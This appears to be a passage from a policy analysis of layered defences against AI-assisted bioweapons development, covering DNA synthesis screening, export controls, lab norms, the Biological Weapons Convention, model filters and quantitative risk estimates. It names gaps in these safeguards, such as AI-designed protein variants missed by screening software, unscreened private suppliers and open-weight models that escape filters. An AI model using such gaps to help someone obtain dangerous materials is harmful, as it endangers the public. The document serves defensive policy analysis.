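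Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy's wording is so uncertain that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general. There is some evidence for her concern. In 2025, agencies paused 40 projects under an earlier presidential order, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. 虎嗅网 reports that these projects will stay on hold. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training rather than prohibit work that helps to detect and treat disease.

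The policy is mainly meant to prevent accidents rather than weapons. It may still hinder weapons makers by leaving them fewer modified pathogens to steal and fewer methods to copy. It would also require a reviewer to look at grant applications like the ones that some users in Anthropic's five cases drafted with Claude. But a reviewer who works for a state weapons programme would have no reason to object.

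Biosafety committees at universities and institutes are closer to daily laboratory work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed new rules for them in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The current guidelines, first issued nearly 50 years ago, cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend them to natural human pathogens, toxins and other biohazards, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

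The changes listed in a comparison table from NIH (2026) would require institutions to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. Institutions would also have to report any incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, any confirmed or possible infection acquired at work, and any release that might endanger the community. These are safety rules, but a committee that knows what everyone is working on is also more likely to notice a project with no apparent scientific purpose.

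Both sets of rules are conditions of public funding, so a company or foundation that pays for its own research can ignore them unless another law applies. The July policy only commits a working group to exploring how to cover private research, and Congress would have to pass any new legislation.

### Export controls

Under export controls, a seller needs a licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad, and officials can refuse one if they distrust the buyer. The Australia Group, which dates from the 1980s, coordinates these controls for biological and chemical weapons. *Microorganisms*, an article on biosecurity for microbe collections, describes it as an informal group that encourages countries to control dual-use exports. The group can't compel anyone, but its members' national export laws bind companies.

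UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every country. According to *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the resolution requires states to set up and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on related materials. The article cites China's rules on exporting dual-use biological equipment as an example. Each government writes its own laws, though, so the quality of the controls varies widely.

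Much of the equipment used in biology is on general sale, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that these controls can be useful without stopping every purchase. A covert programme that cannot order what it wants from one good supplier has to collect equipment and materials from several, and these may not work together or suit its needs. Its scientists must then do extra research to adapt them, which exposes gaps in their knowledge and creates new technical and managerial problems. The programme loses time, and may stop altogether if it can't solve these problems.

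She thinks export controls, like inspections, help by disrupting the work, in this case mainly the joining of its stages (5). She therefore wants the United States to expand its help for countries with weak export controls, through a State Department programme and projects under Resolution 1540.

The argument is persuasive, but her article gives no case in which mismatched purchases stopped a programme. The evidence from Iraq is mixed. The controls of the time did not stop its purchases, but those purchases later revealed its programme to inspectors. Export controls also do little about a small group that buys everything in its own country. They mainly hinder governments, and the most advanced governments can make much of what they need.

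### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check that the customer is real and has a legitimate reason to want the product. If either check raises a doubt, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

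Screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids began with companies. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology was dual-use. Private developers produced screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily. Nabi reports that an industry consortium whose members screen orders represents 80% of the world's synthesis capacity, but has no way to verify or enforce screening.

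Measuring screening by share of production capacity can make coverage look better than it is, because a few large firms make most of the DNA and a buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, therefore counts companies. Its goal for 2030, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), is for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, and outsiders to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. Withholding that information is wise, but it makes it harder for the public to judge how well the system works.

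AI makes the sequence check harder. Nabi describes research from October 2025 in which screening software missed some AI-designed variants of known harmful proteins. Updated software caught 97% of them, but the researchers warned that checking sequences would not be enough on its own. Customer checks help because they don't depend on recognising the design.

#### The American policy of November 2026

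On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. They will also have to buy benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

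A certified supplier must screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers itself. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

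A violation can immediately end a researcher's funding and bar them from new federal money for up to five years. It can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell to both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI adds that a later administration could revise the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on its funding.

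Specialists interviewed by Science broadly welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do in little time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some of its wording vague and thinks it will create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gronvall pointed out that the policy deals better with new equipment than with machines already in use, and that synthesis isn't the only way to obtain a dangerous organism. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against any pandemic.

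Congress could extend screening to private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every provider selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate and House proposals early in the session that begins in January 2027. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market, partly because firms that screen currently compete with firms that save money by not screening.

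### Britain and the European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation imposes binding export controls directly on exporters in every member state, and Britain has its own export licensing law. British law also requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to notify the government and follow security instructions. Britain and the EU both have binding safety rules for work with genetically modified microbes, but reviewing whether the work could be deliberately misused depends more on funders and institutions.

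Rules on DNA screening have less legal force. In October 2024, the British government issued voluntary guidance asking suppliers to check orders and customers. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require screening, but the European Parliament and the member governments must agree to it before it can become law.

American rules may affect suppliers abroad before other countries pass their own. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that conditions for selling in the United States could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening. This would be much quicker than negotiating a treaty in Geneva, but it would have less effect on suppliers that don't want American customers.

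### Laboratories for hire

Contract laboratories carry out experiments for clients, and some automated ones take instructions over the internet. They could weaken a barrier that DNA screening doesn't affect, the need for laboratory skill, because a client who can't grow cells can pay them to do it. In Nabi's view, automation is already weakening the separation between designing something on a computer and making it, because it removes human judgement from the process.

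The obvious safeguard is to check customers much as DNA suppliers do. Before accepting a job, the laboratory would confirm who the client is, whether the institution exists, and whether the work fits the stated purpose. At a traditional contract laboratory, the staff who handle the samples can also notice problems later. A highly automated laboratory has fewer such staff, so it needs to be more careful before it starts. The duties NTI describes in the November policy fall on sellers of DNA and synthesizers, not on firms that run experiments for clients.

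Governments could also control laboratory equipment. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a federal licence for sensitive machines, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase and a register of owners. This would extend some of the controls on exports to domestic sales. It would also burden thousands of ordinary laboratories unless the list of machines stayed short, and much of the equipment biologists use is too common to license.

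### Why both camps support supply controls

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 50 specialists in AI, biology and policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants considered safeguards on models necessary but insufficient, because a malicious user can turn to other tools. They thought the most practical measures at present were outside the model. Several pointed to DNA screening, which the federation calls a defence at the "digital-physical boundary", and to other supply-chain checks.

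A check at that boundary works regardless of which AI model the buyer used, because the DNA supplier still sees the order even if the buyer turned to a permissive chatbot or an open-weight model. Such checks fit arms-control scholars' view that the hard part of making a weapon is physical. AI companies have a further reason to like them, since another industry bears most of the cost. But FAI notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, also signed the June 2026 letter asking for it.

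The sources don't fully agree. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports export controls, but her article doesn't discuss DNA screening, and she counts DNA synthesis among the technologies whose dangers people have exaggerated. The Belfer Center thinks physical obstacles still matter but are weakening, which makes it more urgent to strengthen them and riskier to rely on them.

Past cases provide little evidence of how much DNA screening would achieve, because the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo worked with organisms that exist in nature and didn't need to order a genome. Screening should be most useful against an organism with no natural source, because its maker would have to buy the DNA or a machine to produce it. AI design tools may one day make such organisms possible, but checking orders against a list of known dangerous sequences is least reliable for designs that resemble nothing on it.

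## Which layer acts on which barrier

A measure can hinder a weapons maker by raising one of the six barriers, or by stopping AI from lowering it. The table shows how five kinds of measure affect each barrier. Filters and restricted weights both act on the AI model, but they have separate columns because a filter works only while a company controls the model. The entries are judgements as of December 2026, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

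| Barrier | Filters and account checks | Restricted weights and data | Treaty | Laboratory norms | Supply controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent | Little or none | None | Some, by making the weapons illegal and disreputable | Some, among scientists | None |
| 2. Written knowledge | Strong on protected models | Strong until an open model catches up | None | Weak | None |
| 3. Tacit knowledge | Some, by withholding help with failed experiments | Weak | Some, if inspections break up teams | Some, if skilled people refuse to help | Weak |
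| 4. Materials | Weak | None | Some, through national laws | Some, through secure storage | Strong for anything a maker has to buy |
| 5. Joining the stages | Some, by withholding help with planning | Weak | Some, if inspections force a programme to move | Some, if specialists refuse to join | Some, by forcing a programme to use mismatched equipment |
| 6. Staying hidden | Some, through account monitoring | Some, by keeping users where a company can see them | Strong with inspections, weak without them | Some, if colleagues report what they see | Some, through records of orders |

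The strictest filters refuse more than 95% of risky prompts, which makes written knowledge much harder to get from a model. They do less to limit tacit knowledge, some of which novices can pick up from videos and practice. Restricting access to model weights and data also withholds knowledge, but the effect wears off once somebody publishes an equally capable model.

Many of the treaty's entries depend on inspections that don't exist yet. For now, the treaty acts mainly on intent, and on materials through the laws that Article IV requires.

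Laboratory norms depend on the people who work in the laboratory. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at a large research institution, describes official guidance under which scientists should follow the rules when unsupervised, watch for risks, and act even where no rule exists yet. Scientists who do this could slightly raise several barriers for anyone who needs a laboratory's staff or stock, but not for someone who works alone at home.

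Few measures affect intent, but the Asilomar principles address it directly. Berke and colleagues want any restriction on dangerous capabilities to come with efforts to reduce the incentives for acquiring them.

### Four kinds of attacker

A lone novice lacks nearly everything needed to make a biological weapon, so almost any barrier can be enough to stop them. Chan and colleagues think novices gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, which is what filters block. Supply controls also matter, because a novice has no laboratory stock to use. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, grants that an unrestricted model could help someone handle, grow and store an organism. But he considers obtaining the right strain and dispersing the product bigger obstacles, and complains that warnings about AI tend to leave them out.

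A small skilled group can do more with the same help. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn better information into practical capacity by pooling skills and equipment. AI might also stand in for a specialist the group lacks, as Anthropic's crop exercise suggested. But a group has more people who might talk and makes more purchases that someone could trace, as Aum Shinrikyo feared. Supply checks and ordinary policing are therefore probably the most useful measures against such groups, supported by filters and user vetting.

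A scientist with a laboratory already has the knowledge, the skill and often the material. A DNA supplier would see a legitimate customer, and an AI company might approve the same person for trusted access. The main barriers left are intent and the need to hide the work from colleagues, so laboratory norms, secure storage and oversight matter most. If the FBI was right that a laboratory scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the case suggests how badly these safeguards can fail.

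Filters are least effective against state programmes, which can run an open-weight model on their own computers or train one. Chan and colleagues expect states to make smaller relative gains from AI because they start from a high level, but say that even a modest gain could matter more when combined with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. Inspections and export controls act on the barriers that have hindered state programmes most. Filters can still provide evidence, as when a blocked grant application alerted Anthropic to research at a military institute.

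### A worked sum

A simple calculation helps to compare filters with measures that don't involve AI. Suppose AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by R. Someone with a 1% chance without AI then has a chance of R% with it. A perfect filter on every available model would return the chance to 1%, and so remove this share of the risk:

1 − 1/R

If R is 1, AI makes no difference and the filter removes nothing. Hong and colleagues estimated R at 1.42 from the Active Site trial, and at that value the filter removes about 30%. At 2.62, the top of their interval, it removes about 62%.

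Real filters are imperfect. If they withhold only 80% of the extra help, an R of 1.42 falls to about 1.08, and risk falls by about 24% instead of 30%. Uneven coverage lowers the benefit further. If the best models are perfectly protected but an unprotected one still multiplies the chance of success by 1.2, the attacker will use that one, and risk falls by only about 15%.

A measure that cuts either the number of attempts or everyone's baseline chance of success by 30% would reduce the risk by as much as the perfect filter does at 1.42, and it would work just as well if AI had never existed. Using the measure and the filter together would remove about half the risk, provided that neither interferes with the other. However, 30% is only the cut needed to match the filter, and nobody has shown that DNA screening, inspections or any other measure achieves it.

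The value of R is the weakest part of the calculation. The estimate of 1.42 is for novices doing laboratory tasks with models from 2025. R may be different for building a weapon, and nobody knows what it is for 2026 models. R could be higher for a whole project than for a single task, because small gains compound. If AI raised the chance of success by 10% at each of five independent stages, the chance of completing all five would rise by about 61%. R could also be lower for a whole project, if the project usually fails at a stage where AI doesn't help.

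Forecasters expect laboratory uplift to translate only partly into risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with a strong forecasting record and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of novices finished the central tasks with AI and 5% without it.

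A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore little more than doubled the estimated risk. By this calculation, a perfect filter would remove about 57% of the increased risk, compared with 80% if the risk had risen fivefold. One likely reason the risk rose less than the uplift is that the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether novices can use a chatbot.

### Where the camps differ

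#### How much AI helps now

Much of the disagreement about R comes from people trusting different studies. In Zhang and colleagues' computer exercises, novices with AI gave right answers about three and a half times as often as those without it. Based on that result, R could be 3.5, and a perfect filter would remove 71% of the risk. The study's own figure of 4.16 would overstate R because it compares odds, not probabilities. Based on the main result of the Active Site trial, where the AI group did no better, the filter would remove none of the risk. According to Transformer, the barriers to an attack are hard to identify, and it is even harder to know whether AI is reducing them.

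Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

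The median risk estimate was still 0.3% when Parry and colleagues ran their survey some months later, though it should have jumped if those earlier answers were a reliable guide. The panels and questions differed somewhat, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that people expect a test result to alarm them more than it does.

#### How fast the help is growing

In its statement on biosecurity, NTI says the technological barriers to building engineered agents keep dropping. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected slow change in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish the central tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If success without AI stayed at 6.6%, R for those tasks would be about 1.06 in 2026 and 1.7 in 2030. A perfect filter would then remove about 6% of the risk in 2026 and 40% in 2030.

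These forecasters have a mixed record. They overestimated how well novices would do in 2025, with or without AI, and the virologists' overestimates were the largest. Most participants in the earlier survey made the opposite mistake about written tests, expecting AI to take years longer than it did. This gives some reason to expect laboratory results to lag behind test scores, but not to be confident about how long the lag will last.

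#### Which attacker matters

A filter that stops only novices does little to reduce the total risk if most of it comes from other people. Suppose novices accounted for a tenth of the risk before AI, and AI doubled the risk from novices but from nobody else. A perfect filter would undo that increase, removing about 9% of the new total. If novices had accounted for half the original risk, it would remove a third.

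*Who Should We Fear More* uses a mathematical model in which an attacker must complete a series of independent steps. Weak attackers far outnumber powerful ones, but a successful attacker is most likely to be a powerful one, because weak attackers usually fail at some step. As the number of steps falls, the most likely attacker quickly becomes a weaker one. Arms-control scholars are therefore right to concentrate on states while many steps remain, but AI companies' concern about ordinary people becomes more pressing if AI and automated laboratories remove enough steps. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how power and success are distributed, so it is more useful for explaining the disagreement between the two groups than for resolving it.

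#### How much weight a rare catastrophe deserves

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI on attacks by lone individuals. If AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a fairly complex virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. People who accept these estimates can still disagree about how to treat a very small chance of a very large loss.

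The figure is an average over rare disasters. It implies about 1.4 million deaths in each disaster and none in most years. Someone who accepts this way of counting can justify expensive precautions on weak evidence. Mauroni asks instead how much the US government should spend on such a remote risk when a natural pandemic is much more probable. He would rather invest in laboratory biosecurity and intelligence on potential attackers.

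Expected deaths are a reasonable basis for policy only if the probabilities used to calculate them are meaningful. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, that range implies between five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, which supports running more trials.

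### Speed, coverage, enforcement and cost

AI companies can act fastest. Anthropic can retrain a classifier within weeks, while the November policy on DNA suppliers takes full effect only in October 2027. Treaty inspections are unlikely before the 2030s. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that diplomacy by consensus can discourage timely action on new technology. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a final document.

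Every layer has gaps. A filter covers only one company's models. The BWC binds nearly every government, but it reaches individuals only through national law. DNA screening misses material obtained from a careless supplier or from nature. Codes of conduct may cover less than their number suggests. The Swiss project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* heard from more than 30 academic institutes in the life sciences, and only one reportedly had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour. Participants said their strict safety rules already addressed many security concerns, which is plausible for theft or accidents but less so for a decision to publish risky results.

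American research funders can enforce their rules by withdrawing money. Company policies are harder to enforce from outside, although California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A customer whose account is banned may regain access within days. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has the widest legal authority but the weakest means of enforcement.

Filters currently heavily restrict the scientists they affect, because Anthropic's filters keep its best public model from doing professional biology. Controls on data and DNA can be narrower, as long as officials keep the lists short. Training in laboratory norms places little burden on scientists, but bans on funding can stop useful projects, as happened with the paused tuberculosis research. Inspections would take up staff time and might expose trade secrets. The treaty also includes a commitment to peaceful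 exchange, which makes it the only layer that offers scientists something in return.

On these four points, filters and supply controls look like the best immediate investments, with filters aimed at the most capable models. Neither does much to stop a determined government, which is the strongest reason to keep working on a treaty, even though that is slow.

### Whether AI crowds out the treaty

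Lentzos and colleagues worry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI will distract people from other dangers. They welcome the money and initiatives that the debate about AI has produced, but warn that it takes up high-level attention and may narrow the view of the threat. The treaty could lose negotiating time, money or political interest as a result.

There is little sign that the Working Group has lost negotiating time to AI. According to CBW Events, the group has seven topics, and AI would come under only one of them, the review of science and technology. The group had spent 50 working days on substance before its August 2026 session. At that session, delegates argued mainly about sanctions, donors, verification and confidence-building reports. In opening remarks, the chair, Meyer, cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses as a reason to finish the work. A one-person delegation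 may still have to choose between a briefing on AI and a negotiation.

There is less evidence on whether AI has drawn money away from the treaty. The European Union has urged treaty members to pay their overdue contributions, and UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* explains that some practical support, such as help for African members, depends on donations. At least some donors still fund this work. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* (2026) describes a $4.5 million agreement that pays for legal advice, training and outreach in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific from March 2026 to March 2029. We can't tell from this what governments would have given if nobody had worried about chatbots. But verification had been deadlocked for two decades before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the main cause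 of the treaty's weakness.

Pandemic preparedness may be a more serious competitor for money. Nabi, quoted by Mauroni, argues that American spending on pandemics, including an almost $10 billion expansion of the national stockpile, crowds out measures against deliberate attacks, such as monitoring DNA orders and unusual equipment purchases. This is still an argument about priorities, since stockpiles and disease surveillance would also help after some attacks.

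Attention to AI may do more harm by narrowing the range of attackers people study. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, of a British think tank, who think AI companies focus too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states, organised groups and other weapons. Much of the evidence supports them. The largest trials tested novices, but the five cases Anthropic reported in September involved working scientists. Better tests of how AI helps skilled teams would correct this without diverting attention from the treaty.

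### Whether company filters excuse governments

Several governments have so far acted themselves, though they could have treated company filters as a reason not to. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that China added an article on AI safety to its Cybersecurity Law. A Chinese technical framework also lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a safety risk, and places AI applications that design pathogens in its "major" or "especially major" risk tiers. This classification shows that Chinese regulators don't regard the problem as one for companies alone, but it doesn't prove that officials enforce anything.

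The companies also don't say that filters are enough, since their leaders have asked Congress to regulate DNA suppliers. The worry applies more strongly to American laws. California and New York let each developer write its own safety framework, and federal review before release is still voluntary. Herzog and colleagues point out that companies usually notice serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted their own valuable models. A state that lets developers set the standard therefore depends on businesses to limit their own sales.

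### Proposals to join the layers

Governments could treat model safeguards as part of their duty under Article IV of the BWC to prevent biological weapons work. A country would require its AI developers to test models for dangerous biological capabilities and protect those that have them. It could describe these rules in its yearly confidence-building report. This wouldn't require amending the treaty, and it would connect the treaty with the people who control the models.

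Adding technical standards in this way has a precedent. Arms Control Law's *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards* (2020) reports that the 2011 Review Conference endorsed the value of voluntary biosafety and biosecurity standards in a one-line entry under Article IV. The aim behind that entry was achieved only in December 2019. A similar entry about AI would probably be just as slow to take effect if governments waited for one another, but any member can adopt its own rules now and call them part of its treaty duty.

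Members could disagree about what the duty includes. One government might claim that another breaks the treaty by letting a company publish a capable model's weights, and the other could reply that restricting the model would violate the promise of peaceful exchange. No treaty body could settle the dispute. Members would be wise to start with duties that are easier to accept, such as testing models before release and reporting serious misuse, and address open weights later.

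Companies could also share more of what they learn about misuse. Hersman and Nelson propose lasting partnerships in which officials would explain the threats from states and terrorists, and companies would help officials understand what AI systems produce. Mauroni doubts that this will ever happen, but Anthropic has already told governments about some of its findings, which suggests that companies can at least share information with governments.

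This proposal deserves support because it links layers with access to different information. A company may have months of suspicious conversations but no right to enter a laboratory, and a government that could inspect one may not know which to visit. Reports of misuse could also help DNA suppliers or export officials identify customers who need a closer look.

Careless sharing of such findings would put innocent people under suspicion, because most of the state-linked research that Anthropic found in its wider search was ordinary civilian science. An American company that reports foreign scientists to Washington would also look partisan to other governments, and Russia has already used the treaty's procedures to publicise accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. A workable scheme would need a common threshold for reporting, a way to correct mistakes, and a way for governments to check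 the evidence before acting on it.

Chan and colleagues take a broader approach and assign each control point to whoever can operate it, including the cloud companies that rent out the computers many AI models run on. These companies could verify customers and watch for misuse even when somebody else built the model, which might recover some of the control that developers lose by publishing weights. Their customer checks are inconsistent, though, and a user with suitable hardware doesn't need a cloud company. Chan and colleagues also identify a gap for regulators, the lack of binding verification for DNA synthesis and model access. The November policy has since begun to fill the gap in synthesis for buyers with federal funding.

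None of these arrangements gives developers, officials and weapons specialists an obvious place to agree on the details. Shaw and colleagues want a standing forum, and say that several leading AI companies and multiple governments have endorsed continuing the Asilomar process. They intend it to strengthen the BWC rather than replace it, and warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which organised the first conference, plans a second for April 2027 with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants could draft a reporting threshold or a common set of tests there, which governments could adopt without waiting for consensus in Geneva. The forum could not force companies or governments to follow them.
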